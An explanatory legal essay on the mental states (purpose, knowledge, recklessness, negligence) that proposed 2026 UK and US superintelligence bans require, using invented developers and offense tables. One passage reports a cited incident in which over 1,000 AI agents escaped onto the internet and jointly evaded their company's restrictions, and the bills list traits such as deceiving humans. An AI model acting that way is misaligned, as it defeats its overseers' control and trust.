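# Purpose, knowledge, recklessness or strict liability: the mental state required for superintelligence offenses

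## What is a mental state in criminal law, and what are the levels?

A mental state, or mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), is what the accused must have intended, known, risked or failed to notice for an act to be a crime. Most serious crimes combine a forbidden act with a mental state, and the prosecution has to prove both beyond a reasonable doubt. For example, someone who leaves a restaurant in another customer's coat commits theft if she meant to take it, but not if she thought it was hers. Legislatures can choose to punish only people who wanted to cause a harm, or also people who saw a risk of it and went ahead, or even people who never thought about the risk but should have.

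The choice of mental state matters for a law against developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. One company may set out to build such a system, while another may only want the most capable general-purpose model it can get and reach superintelligence along the way. Both have done much the same work, so whether the second has committed a crime depends on the mental state the legislature wrote into the offense. Two bills from September 2026 have made this a practical question.

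### Why the act is not enough

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal of a man who had driven 110 pounds of marijuana over the Mexican border in a secret compartment. Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented and gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico who gets a gift-wrapped package from his mother and decides to carry it home without learning what is inside. If the package holds drugs, the child has done what a smuggler does, but Kennedy called the child's state of mind "totally innocent" unless the child was aware of a high probability that the package held drugs.

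A conviction publicly condemns as well as punishes, and it loses force if it falls on people like that child. Herbert Wechsler, the chief drafter of the *Model Penal Code*, complained in *On Culpability and Crime* (1962) that courts had weakened this moral force through imprecise and inconsistent decisions about mental states.

Law professor Scott England's *Default Culpability Requirements* traces the guilty-mind rule in English courts to around the middle of the thirteenth century. At first judges looked for much the same thing in every crime, a "vicious will". Over the centuries they came to require different intents for different crimes, such as an intent to steal for larceny and an intent to burn a dwelling for arson. The vocabulary also grew to include "willfully", "maliciously", "feloniously", "general intent" and "specific intent", but most of these terms had no settled meaning.

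"Malice" was causing trouble as recently as 1997, when a Massachusetts judge told the jury in a nanny's murder trial that malice depended on whether a reasonable person, knowing what she knew, would have seen a substantial risk of death in her intentional act. Simons (2022), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, an essay that dates from 2003, points out that the instruction sounds strict because it contains the words "intentional" and "known", but its standard for the risk of death is ordinary negligence. Taken literally, it would make a beginning driver guilty of murder if he forgot to check the blind spot while changing lanes on a busy highway and killed someone.

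The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962. Its drafters replaced malice and similar terms with four terms, each with a written definition. The code is a model statute with no legal force of its own, but more than thirty states have criminal codes that show its influence, according to Scott England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2023).

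### The four levels

The *Model Penal Code* defines the levels of mental state in section 2.02(2). The example of a driver hitting a pedestrian is enough to show how they differ.

A person acts purposely toward a result when causing it is his "conscious object". Justice Elena Kagan, in the lead opinion of a 2021 U.S. Supreme Court case on violent felonies, gave the example of a driver who steers at a neighbor he reviles because he wants to hit him. Such a driver acts purposely even if he will probably miss, provided he thinks a hit is possible. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) tests for purpose by asking whether the defendant would regard himself as having failed if the result did not occur, as this driver would if the neighbor jumped clear.

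Kagan's second driver is fleeing a crime, sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps driving. Hitting the man is not his object, since he would prefer a clear road. But he is aware that a collision is "practically certain", which is what the drafters meant by knowledge of a result.

For recklessness, Justice Kavanaugh (2021), dissenting in the same case, *Borden v. United States*, described someone who drives at 80 miles an hour through a neighborhood and runs over a child. This driver neither wants to hit anyone nor thinks it practically certain that he will, but he sees the danger. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and his disregard has to be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. The definition therefore covers both the driver's mind and his conduct. Jurors also have to weigh the nature and purpose of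 what he was doing, since a risk that is unjustifiable for someone late to lunch may be justified for an ambulance driver with a dying patient.

A driver on the same street spends several seconds choosing a song. He is not reckless, because he never thinks about pedestrians. He is negligent if he should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if his failure to perceive it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Everyday carelessness does not meet this standard.

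Under section 2.02(5), proof of a higher level satisfies a requirement of any lower one, so proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, and proof of knowledge satisfies one of recklessness. Simons notes that purpose and knowledge depend only on the mind of the accused and negligence almost only on an outside standard, with recklessness in between.

The difference between levels can be small. Kavanaugh argued that knowledge and recklessness about consequences differ only in degree, since in both cases the person knows he is endangering somebody, and only how likely he thinks the harm is changes. Yet that difference can greatly affect a sentence. In *Borden*, the justices held by five votes to four that an earlier conviction for reckless assault did not count as a "violent felony" toward a 15-year minimum sentence for armed career criminals.

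### A level for each element

Judges had usually attached the older words to a crime as a whole. The Code's drafters instead attached a mental state to each element, meaning each thing the prosecution must prove. Lawyers call this approach element analysis. An element can be the accused's conduct, a circumstance around it or a result of it.

Suppose the pedestrian is a police officer out of uniform, and a statute punishes anyone who "causes bodily harm to a police officer" without naming a mental state. Scott England analyzes this statute under section 2.02(3) of the Code, which requires the prosecution to prove at least recklessness about any element for which the legislature has named no level. So the driver must have consciously disregarded both a risk of hurting someone and a risk that the person was an officer. If he reasonably took the victim for a civilian, he has not committed this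 crime, though he may well have committed a lesser one.

The drafters chose recklessness as the default for practical reasons. Legislatures traditionally say so when they want to require purpose or knowledge, and the drafters regarded negligence as "an exceptional basis of liability" that a legislature should choose explicitly.

Section 2.02(4) sets a different rule for statutes that name one level without tying it to a particular element. If a statute punishes anyone who "knowingly causes bodily harm to a police officer", the knowledge requirement applies to everything after it, so the defendant must know both that he is hurting someone and that the victim is an officer. Simons calls this the "travel" rule. It applies unless "a contrary purpose plainly appears". One crime can also require different levels for different elements. A burglar must enter a building with the purpose of committing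 a crime inside, but according to the Code's commentary, the more serious grade, burglary of a dwelling at night, requires only recklessness about whether the building is a dwelling and whether it is night.

These rules bind a court only where a legislature has enacted them, and many legislatures enacted something weaker. Scott England reviewed the twenty-five states whose mental-state provisions follow the Code and found that the overwhelming majority lack a default rule substantially like section 2.02(3). Without one, courts often interpret a statute that specifies no mental state as imposing strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of any mental state on at least one element. The Code allows strict liability only within narrow limits.

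About three quarters of the states that followed the Code wrote "intentionally" instead of "purposely". Congress has never enacted a general code like it, and federal statutes still contain words such as "willfully". In 1970 a national commission deplored the federal courts' "confused and inconsistent ad hoc approach" (reprinted in Open Casebook). The Supreme Court has since borrowed a good deal from the Code. Kagan, for example, drew on section 2.02 for her definitions in *Borden* (American Law Institute, 2021). But the justices borrow case by case, so the drafters of a federal superintelligence offense could not omit the mental state and rely on courts to read in recklessness.

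Lawyers in England and Wales mostly divide a crime into an external act and a mental element, as Child explains in a chapter on teaching the subject. They use "intention" where the Code uses "purpose". An English jury may also find intention when the accused foresaw a result as virtually certain, which the Code would treat as knowledge.

### Taking "developing a superintelligent system" apart

A crime of "developing a superintelligent system" can be split into parts using a method from the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2016), an earlier draft of the same project. The method counts only the bodily movement as conduct. "Killing" therefore combines a movement (pulling a trigger) with a result (a death). In a law against using another person's car, "using" combines a movement (pressing the accelerator) with a circumstance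 (that in context the movement amounts to use).

Like "killing", "developing" involves both conduct and a result. The conduct is typing the commands that start a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or ordering someone else to do so. The result is that a new system exists. The word "superintelligent" can defensibly be classified in two ways.

On one reading, the requirement that the thing developed be "superintelligent" is a circumstance. The Commission's draft counts any characteristic of a result as a circumstance, and treats nearly all words that modify a verb the same way. "Superintelligent" has the same grammatical role as "a human being" in the requirement that the thing killed be a human being, or "property of another" in the requirement that the thing destroyed be property of another.

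The other reading makes it a result. A victim is a human being before the killer does anything, whereas no superintelligence exists when the developer starts the run that might create it. The Code's commentary, which the Ninth Circuit reprinted in *Jewell*, supports this reading when the required mental state is knowledge. It separates existing facts from results because a result is "necessarily a matter of the future at the time of acting".

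The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission found that no modern code gives a clear way to tell the kinds of element apart, so neither the Code nor the state codes that followed it can settle the matter. This has caused trouble at trial. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *State v. Crosby*, a homicide case over the death of a dependent person, jurors asked what "result" and "circumstance" meant in the definition of recklessness. The defense objected that the judge's answer let them convict if the defendant was aware of the victim's "skin breakdown", whether or not she knew that it could kill. The court held that the recklessness had to concern death itself, not a circumstance that later led to death, according to the case note in OregonLaws' *Manslaughter in the first degree*. By analogy, a developer who knew its next model might be an alarmingly good programmer would not be reckless about superintelligence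 on that ground alone.

The two readings produce different demands at the top two levels and the same demand at the bottom two.

| Level | Superintelligence as a circumstance | Superintelligence as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer is aware that the system is superintelligent, or believes or hopes that it is | Bringing about superintelligence is the developer's conscious object |
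| Knowledge | The developer is aware of a high probability that the system is superintelligent, and does not actually believe the opposite | The developer is aware that superintelligence is practically certain to follow |
| Recklessness | The developer consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the system is superintelligent | The developer consciously disregards such a risk that the run will produce superintelligence |
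| Negligence | The developer should be aware of such a risk and is not | The developer should be aware of such a risk and is not |

A developer that expects superintelligence from its next run, and dreads it, acts with purpose on the circumstance reading, because belief is enough. On the result reading it does not, because superintelligence is not its aim. A developer that puts the chance at 75% may well meet the "high probability" test for knowledge on the circumstance reading, since Simons finds a hint in the commentary that the phrase means considerably more than 50%. But it is hard to call 75% practical certainty, which the result reading requires.

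That second difference would not arise in every jurisdiction. New Jersey's statute, which the court quotes in *State v. Martin*, uses "high probability" for circumstances and "practically certain" for results. But the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission proposed practical certainty for both, and Simons doubts that two thresholds are worth the trouble.

The classification also affects attempts, which matter here because the authorities would presumably want to stop a training run before it finished. For an attempt, codes modeled on the *Model Penal Code* generally require at least knowledge, or an equivalent belief, about the result, even if recklessness is enough for the completed crime. They generally don't raise the requirement for circumstances. So if the completed offense required only recklessness, prosecutors in a case about an interrupted run could rely on recklessness if the element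 were a circumstance, but would need at least knowledge or an equivalent belief if it were a result.

For the act of starting a run, the result reading seems better, because the commentary's reason for treating future events differently applies exactly. Once a model exists, whether it is superintelligent is a present fact that somebody could check, so the circumstance reading is the natural one for crimes of copying, selling or operating it. Legislators can avoid the dispute by specifying a level of mental state for each element.

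A developer might know exactly what its model can do but misread the legal definition of superintelligence. Under Section 2.02(9), a mistake about what the criminal law means is generally no excuse. A mistake about some other body of law can be a defense, though Simons thinks the line between the two badly needs clarification. The developer's mistake probably will not be a defense if the definition is in the criminal statute itself, but it might be if the definition comes from a civil regulation.

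### Four invented developers

Four invented developers allow a comparison of the levels on the same facts. Each is a company, which can be a "person" under section 1.13 of the *Model Penal Code*. For simplicity, one executive at each company orders the training run, knows whatever the company knows, and is the person whose mental state counts.

Developer A announces to investors and the people it hires that its goal is superintelligence. If its runs produced only a very good general assistant, it would consider itself to have failed.

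Developer B wants to build the most generally capable model it can and has no particular wish to break the law. Its staff estimate a 10% chance that the next run will produce a model that meets the legal definition of superintelligence. The executive reads the estimate, and the run goes ahead.

Developer C sincerely believes its methods cannot produce superintelligence, but it has not tested this belief and has no estimate like B's on file. C may be right, or it may have missed a risk it should have noticed, like the driver who was looking at the song list.

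Developer D takes every precaution the rules require, including running tests at the prescribed points. The tests give no warning, but D's model unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. D did not want superintelligence, did not expect it and did not ignore a risk it had seen, so it did not act with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. It was negligent only if a reasonable developer would have noticed something that the tests missed.

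## What mental states do the current superintelligence bills require?

Both bills from September 2026 cover some developers who do not intend to build superintelligence. The main offense in the British bill covers reckless disregard as well as intention. The American bill's criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. Both bills would also ban certain steps toward superintelligence, and a developer could commit some of those offenses without thinking about superintelligence at all.

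### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The British bill began with ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the group sees a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on September 8, 2026. Sobel had called for a law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal" nine months earlier, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). "Pursuit" suggests a crime for people trying to build superintelligence, but the bill goes further.

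The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, dates from May 2026. Its definition of a superintelligent system differs by one word ("capabilities" for "capability") from the definition in the bill Sobel introduced, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Other clauses may have changed more between May and September, so the offenses and section numbers below are from the May draft.

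Section 3 of the draft covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition contains no comparison with human intelligence, so a system could outperform people at nearly every intellectual task and still fall outside it if it had no means of disabling the state. Sobel apparently thinks such a system is unlikely, since he told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "capable of seizing control of our critical infrastructure".

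The definition also affects the mental state, because the accused's intention or recklessness may have to concern a system that meets it. A company that set out to build a system better than people at most tasks, and gave no thought to armies or police forces, would not obviously intend anything described in section 3.

The draft also regulates precursors. A precursor resource is a measurable input to development, such as computing power. A precursor skill is an ability that grows as a system approaches superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The system must be able to do these things with no more than nominal human involvement, so a model that merely helps a human hacker does not have the hacking skill. A precursor accelerant is a research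 objective that, if achieved, would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research as one.

#### Offenses that carry a life sentence

A person commits the main offense, in section 7, by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligent system, or by acting with "reckless disregard" for the risk of doing so. The draft defines reckless disregard partly by what a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have done.

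Either way, an individual faces up to life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines if the offense continues. The court must also confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved, and normally have them destroyed. When sentencing, the judge must consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation with the authorities. That list does not include whether the offender acted intentionally or recklessly, but the draft does not stop a judge from considering it.

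Section 9 makes it a crime to "intentionally engage in" deploying or operating a superintelligent system, with the same penalties. It is unclear how much of the offense "intentionally" applies to. Suppose Developer D, the careful company whose tests gave no warning, releases its model before anyone realizes it is superintelligent. D intends to release the model but does not intend to release a superintelligence. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s "travel" rule, the mental state would apply to every element, so D would not be guilty. The British draft contains no such rule, so a court would have to decide whether intending the release is enough.

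The answer also affects anyone who runs another company's model. Section 9 has no recklessness version, so an operator who runs a model he suspects may be superintelligent would escape this offense if "intentionally" applies to the whole phrase, but would be guilty if it applies only to the act of running the model. The gap matters less for developers, because section 7 already covers reckless development.

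Section 14 bans intentional work on a precursor accelerant, again with a maximum of life imprisonment. For automated research, the developer must have the objective of getting AI systems to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". The section doesn't require the developer to want or expect superintelligence. Developer B, which puts the chance of superintelligence from its next run at 10%, and Developer C, which believes its methods can't produce it, would both commit this offense if they set out to automate their research this way. They could avoid the offense by having a person approve the goals, designs and methods before each material stage, because the AI would then lack material autonomy under section 6.

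A prosecutor might find section 14 much easier to use than section 7, because a company's research plan would probably show whether it meant to automate its research. Few companies would write down that they meant to build a system capable of disabling the police.

#### Offenses that depend on a reasonable excuse

Under section 13 the Home Secretary would prescribe precautions for AI developers, and a developer that failed to take them "without reasonable excuse" would commit an offense. The precautions must include filtering training data, avoiding training methods that reward precursor skills, and managing other abilities likely to carry over into those skills. This last requirement would affect companies that train general-purpose models, since better programming skills, for example, could plausibly carry over into hacking. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk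 that its work will materially improve a precursor skill.

"Without reasonable excuse" does not match any of the Code's four levels. A company could be convicted for failing to take a precaution without a good excuse, and the prosecution would not have to prove purpose, knowledge or awareness of any risk. The draft doesn't specify which side has to prove the excuse. The penalty is a fine, with the limits left to regulations. Section 20, which sets the penalty, refers to an offense in section 13(7), but 13(7) is about ministerial reviews and the offense is in 13(9), so this looks like a numbering error.

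The same phrase appears in the enforcement provisions. If the Home Secretary reasonably believes that a system's precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, he or she may order the developer to stop work for up to six months, and may renew the order. The developer need not have broken any rule. Disobeying the order without reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

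This procedure could stop Developer D without a dispute about what D knew before the run. D would learn of the danger from the order, and a prosecutor would have to prove only that D disobeyed it without a good excuse. But the procedure works only if officials discover the danger in time, and D's own tests had shown nothing.

Companies that supply compute must report to the Home Secretary when they know or suspect that a customer is using it to commit an offense under the act. Suspicion is a lower threshold than knowledge, but failing to report leads only to a civil penalty.

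Employees are in a harder position because Section 22 treats an individual who is partly responsible for a company's offense, or who takes part in the activities behind it, as having committed the offense. It sets no mental state requirement of its own, but it allows a defense for people who did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps.

### The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

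Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23, as S. 5493 in the Senate. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not public when the bill was announced. The definition changed before they introduced it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives the earlier version of the definition, which covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only equals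 people is therefore no longer a superintelligence under this part of the definition.

The second part of the American bill's definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This part is closer to the British definition. A system can qualify under either part, so a developer trying to build a system that beats human performance at most tasks would be aiming at superintelligence as the bill defines it, even if the developer is sure it can control the result.

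#### Precursor traits and the pause

The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

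Reason's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, current AI already has some of these traits. When they announced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

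If the sponsors' description is right, leading developers would be violating the ban as soon as it took effect, though they could still argue that automating some research tasks is not the same as automating "the process" of research. They could not easily claim ignorance, since the sponsors have publicly told them that their models have these abilities.

The bill also includes a temporary pause, which Stan reports would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (the individual calculations a computer performs during training). The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The pause is the easiest part of the bill for a prosecutor because a company has to plan and pay for the computing in a training run,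 so it will normally know how large the run is.

#### Which mental state?

In their September 3 summary, the sponsors promise penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions, but they do not mention a mental state. The word "attempts" might imply a mental state above recklessness, but the summary came out before the bill, so it is poor evidence of what the penalty clause requires.

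The best evidence of the required mental state is Reason's statement, made after the bill's introduction, that the criminal penalties reach reckless violations and "not just intentional ones". This is a critic's paraphrase, and it doesn't settle whether the developer must have been reckless about the risk that the system was superintelligent, that it had a precursor trait, or that the developer was breaking the rules in some other way. No general federal code would settle this either.

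The difference would matter a lot for Developer C, which sincerely believes that its methods cannot produce superintelligence. That belief is a good defense if the recklessness has to concern superintelligence. If the recklessness has to concern a precursor trait, the belief is irrelevant, and C would be guilty if it saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its next model would be able to hack into computers and trained the model anyway.

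A recklessness standard would suit the sponsors' reasons for the bill, which are mostly about companies losing control of AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited an incident in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident. A law that covered only intentional violations would do little about events like this.

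Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that this maximum would apply "in some cases", so some violations may carry less. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

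### The offenses compared

The British rows in this table follow the May draft. In the American rows, the mental state comes from Reason's account and the penalties from the sponsors' summary.

| Bill | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, s. 7(1)(a) | Activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development | Intention | Life; for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
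| UK, s. 7(1)(b) | Activities that risk developing superintelligence or facilitating its development | Reckless disregard | As for s. 7(1)(a) |
| UK, s. 9 | Deploying or operating a superintelligent system | Intention | As for s. 7(1)(a) |
| UK, s. 14 | Work on a precursor accelerant, such as automated AI research | Intention | As for s. 7(1)(a) |
| UK, s. 13(9) | Failing to take prescribed precautions | None, but a reasonable excuse prevents guilt | A fine, with limits set by regulations |
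| UK, s. 19 | Giving false information, or destroying or hiding records | Intention to conceal | Two years, a fine or both |
| UK, s. 30 | Obstructing an inspector | Intention, without reasonable excuse | Two years, a fine or both |
| UK, s. 30 | Disobeying an inspector's demand, an official notice or an emergency direction | None, but a reasonable excuse prevents guilt | Two years, a fine or both |
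| US | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Recklessness or intention | 20 years; for companies, dissolution |
| US | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait | Recklessness or intention | 20 years; for companies, dissolution |
| US | Developing advanced AI during the pause | Recklessness or intention | 20 years; for companies, dissolution |

### Prospects, and a possible treaty

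The British bill is very unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills usually have little chance without government backing, and MPs often propose them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The government has refused to support this one. It does not consider a ban the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower measures on risks to national security, Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is a broader demand than a criminal ban.

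The American bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, praised them but called for "a more measured approach".

In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that it could attract Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but Reason found that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. A ban on self-improvement alone could leave superintelligence out of the offense. Prosecutors would then have to prove only what the developer intended or knew about automating its own research.

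Both bills also call for international agreements. The American one would have the new department work with the State Department toward a ban on superintelligence. Section 32 of the British draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition. It lists what the agreement should include, such as limits on precursors, inspections, and measures to induce other countries to join, but not a duty to create criminal offenses. A country could join such a treaty and enforce it with licenses and fines, or make development a crime only for people who intended to build superintelligence. The British offenses would not cover development wholly within that country, because section 38 excludes activities wholly outside the United Kingdom.

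## Would a purpose requirement reach developers who only want general capability?

A law that punished only people whose purpose was to build superintelligence would reach Developer A, which has announced that goal. It would probably not reach Developer B, which wants to build the most capable general model it can and could say it never aimed for superintelligence. Whether that defense works depends partly on the difference between aiming at a result and foreseeing it, and partly on how the statute defines superintelligence.

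### Aiming and foreseeing

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Memo No. 8* (2017) gives the example of a child rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labor. The advocate is practically certain that the blast will kill the night guard, but would prefer not to injure him. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the advocate destroys the factory purposely, because its destruction is the advocate's "conscious object", but kills the guard only knowingly, because his death is foreseen but does nothing to advance the plan.

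A purpose requirement does reach people who need the prohibited result as a means to something else. Someone who poisons an uncle for the inheritance may care only about the money, but the plan fails if the uncle lives, so his death is also the poisoner's conscious object. Similarly, a company that plans to cure diseases with a system that outperforms human scientists in most fields has the purpose of building that system, even if it cares only about the cures.

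Developer B is more like the bomber. It plans to sell a better model, and that plan succeeds whether or not the model turns out to be superintelligent. Some people in the industry want superintelligence even less. Cappelletti quotes a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the American bill and thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone with that view could work on general capability and foresee superintelligence without wanting it.

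In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the US Supreme Court considered whether the crime of escape required purpose or only knowledge. Several prisoners had escaped from the District of Columbia jail and said they were fleeing fires, threats and beatings. The court of appeals wanted the prosecution to prove that they intended to avoid confinement, which would have let them argue that they only wanted to be safe. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the prosecution only had to prove that the prisoners knew they were leaving without permission.

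Rehnquist noted that the distinction between purpose and knowledge has not seemed important for most crimes. His exceptions included treason and attempt, and he explained that in attempt a heightened mental state separates crime from "otherwise innocuous behavior". A superintelligence ban raises a similar difficulty, because training a dangerous model looks much like training a useful one. Like the prisoners, B says it acted for another reason. That defense can succeed if the offense requires purpose, but it is irrelevant if the offense requires only knowledge and B knew what it was making.

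English law lets a jury find intention based on what the defendant foresaw, within limits. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The trial judge told the jurors they could find the intention needed for murder if Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords substituted a conviction for manslaughter because the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. The Lords held that the jury could find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and Woollin had realized this.

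In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated this as a rule of evidence, though it saw little difference between that and a definition of intention. Under the court's approach, a jury that is sure the accused foresaw a virtual certainty may find intention but does not have to. A jury could therefore decide either way about a developer that was virtually certain of superintelligence but sincerely did not want it. It could not find intention on this basis against Developer B, whose 10% estimate is far below virtual certainty.

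American drafters could create the same uncertainty by writing "with intent" without defining it. The *Model Penal Code* defines "with intent" as purposely, but the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives "intent" a definition equivalent to knowledge. *Solving General and Specific Intent*, a 2025 law review article, proposes that judges translate the old terms "general intent" and "specific intent" into the Code's levels of culpability. A judge reading a superintelligence statute might have to translate "with intent" in the same way, so a legislature that wants to require purpose should use that word and define it.

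### Is general capability superintelligence under another name?

A prosecutor could reply that B wants as much general capability as it can get, and that enough general capability is superintelligence.

As it stands, this argument proves too much. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible does not have the purpose of becoming a billionaire, since she would be pleased with much less. The D.C. Commission's test, described earlier, is whether the accused would consider the project a failure without the result. B would not, because it would be happy to sell a model that was merely better than the last one.

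The prosecutor's reply works better when the developer has a concrete target. Suppose B plans for its next model to outperform human professionals at most kinds of intellectual work. B then wants a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, which is how the introduced American bill reportedly defines superintelligence. It doesn't matter that B calls the product a general assistant or that its executive misread the statute, since a mistake about what the criminal law means is generally no excuse.

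Small changes in the definition of superintelligence greatly affect whether a purpose requirement reaches these developers. Under the wording that Sanders and Casar first announced, which included systems that only match people, a company trying to build an AI that could do many office jobs as well as a good employee would have been aiming at superintelligence. Under the introduced version, the company could reply that it aimed only to match people.

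The reply is much weaker under the British definition, which depends on whether a system can disable the police, the armed forces or other parts of the state. A very capable system might be able to do that, but this ability is not the same thing as general capability. According to Pinsent Masons, Sobel drew a similar distinction when he introduced the bill, telling MPs that AI promised "vast benefits" but that a superintelligent system would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. B wanted a better tool, so it could quote this in its defense.

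Even Developer A would have an argument in Britain, because it may want a superintelligence that could not resist the government. The prosecution would have to prove that A wanted the system to be able to resist, or perhaps that A was virtually certain it would be. In the United States, A would have much less to argue about. A's promise to go ahead only if superintelligence proved safe would not help, because the Code counts a conditional purpose as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent, and under a complete ban the harm is building superintelligence at all.

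Developers C and D clearly lack purpose under either definition. C believes its methods cannot produce superintelligence and D never expected it, so neither had superintelligence as its conscious object.

### Why attempt can bring the purpose requirement back

A ban has to work before the system exists, because the sponsors of both bills fear that nobody could control it afterwards. Prosecutors usually charge unfinished crimes as attempts, and an attempt generally requires more than recklessness about the result even when the completed crime does not.

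Section 5.01 of the Code requires, for every attempt, the mental state of the completed crime and a further requirement that depends on how far the accused got. It covers a person who does everything he planned but is wrong about a fact, as when he buys goods he mistakenly believes are stolen. If the accused did everything needed to cause a result that never happened, as when a bomb fails to explode, the prosecution must prove that he had the purpose of causing the result or believed he would cause it. If he still had work to do, he must have taken a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime.

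Suppose officials stop B's training run halfway through. If B's staff had nothing left to do before the model was finished, the prosecution must prove that B wanted the run to produce superintelligence or believed that it would. B did not want this, and it put the chance at only 10%. If B's engineers still had months of work ahead of them, ordering the run was surely a substantial step. But B had not planned for that work to end in superintelligence, so it probably has not attempted the crime in this case either.

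The step must also strongly corroborate the criminal purpose, as Hawaii's law also requires (Hawaii State Legislature, *Part I. Criminal Attempt*). A and B would start their runs with similar commands on similar computers, so the corroboration would have to come from somewhere else, such as A's announcements to investors.

The table shows the outcomes under a law that requires recklessness for the completed offense and treats superintelligence as a result element. The table assumes that running a 10% risk is reckless.

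| What happens to the run | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Officials stop it halfway | Guilty of attempt | Not guilty |
| It finishes and produces an ordinary model | Guilty of attempt | Not guilty |
| It finishes and produces a superintelligence | Guilty of the completed offense | Guilty of the completed offense |

If ten developers made B's decision and the 10% estimate was right, on average one would commit an offense, though all ten had taken the same risk. Prosecutors could charge that developer only once a superintelligence existed, when a trial might not help much.

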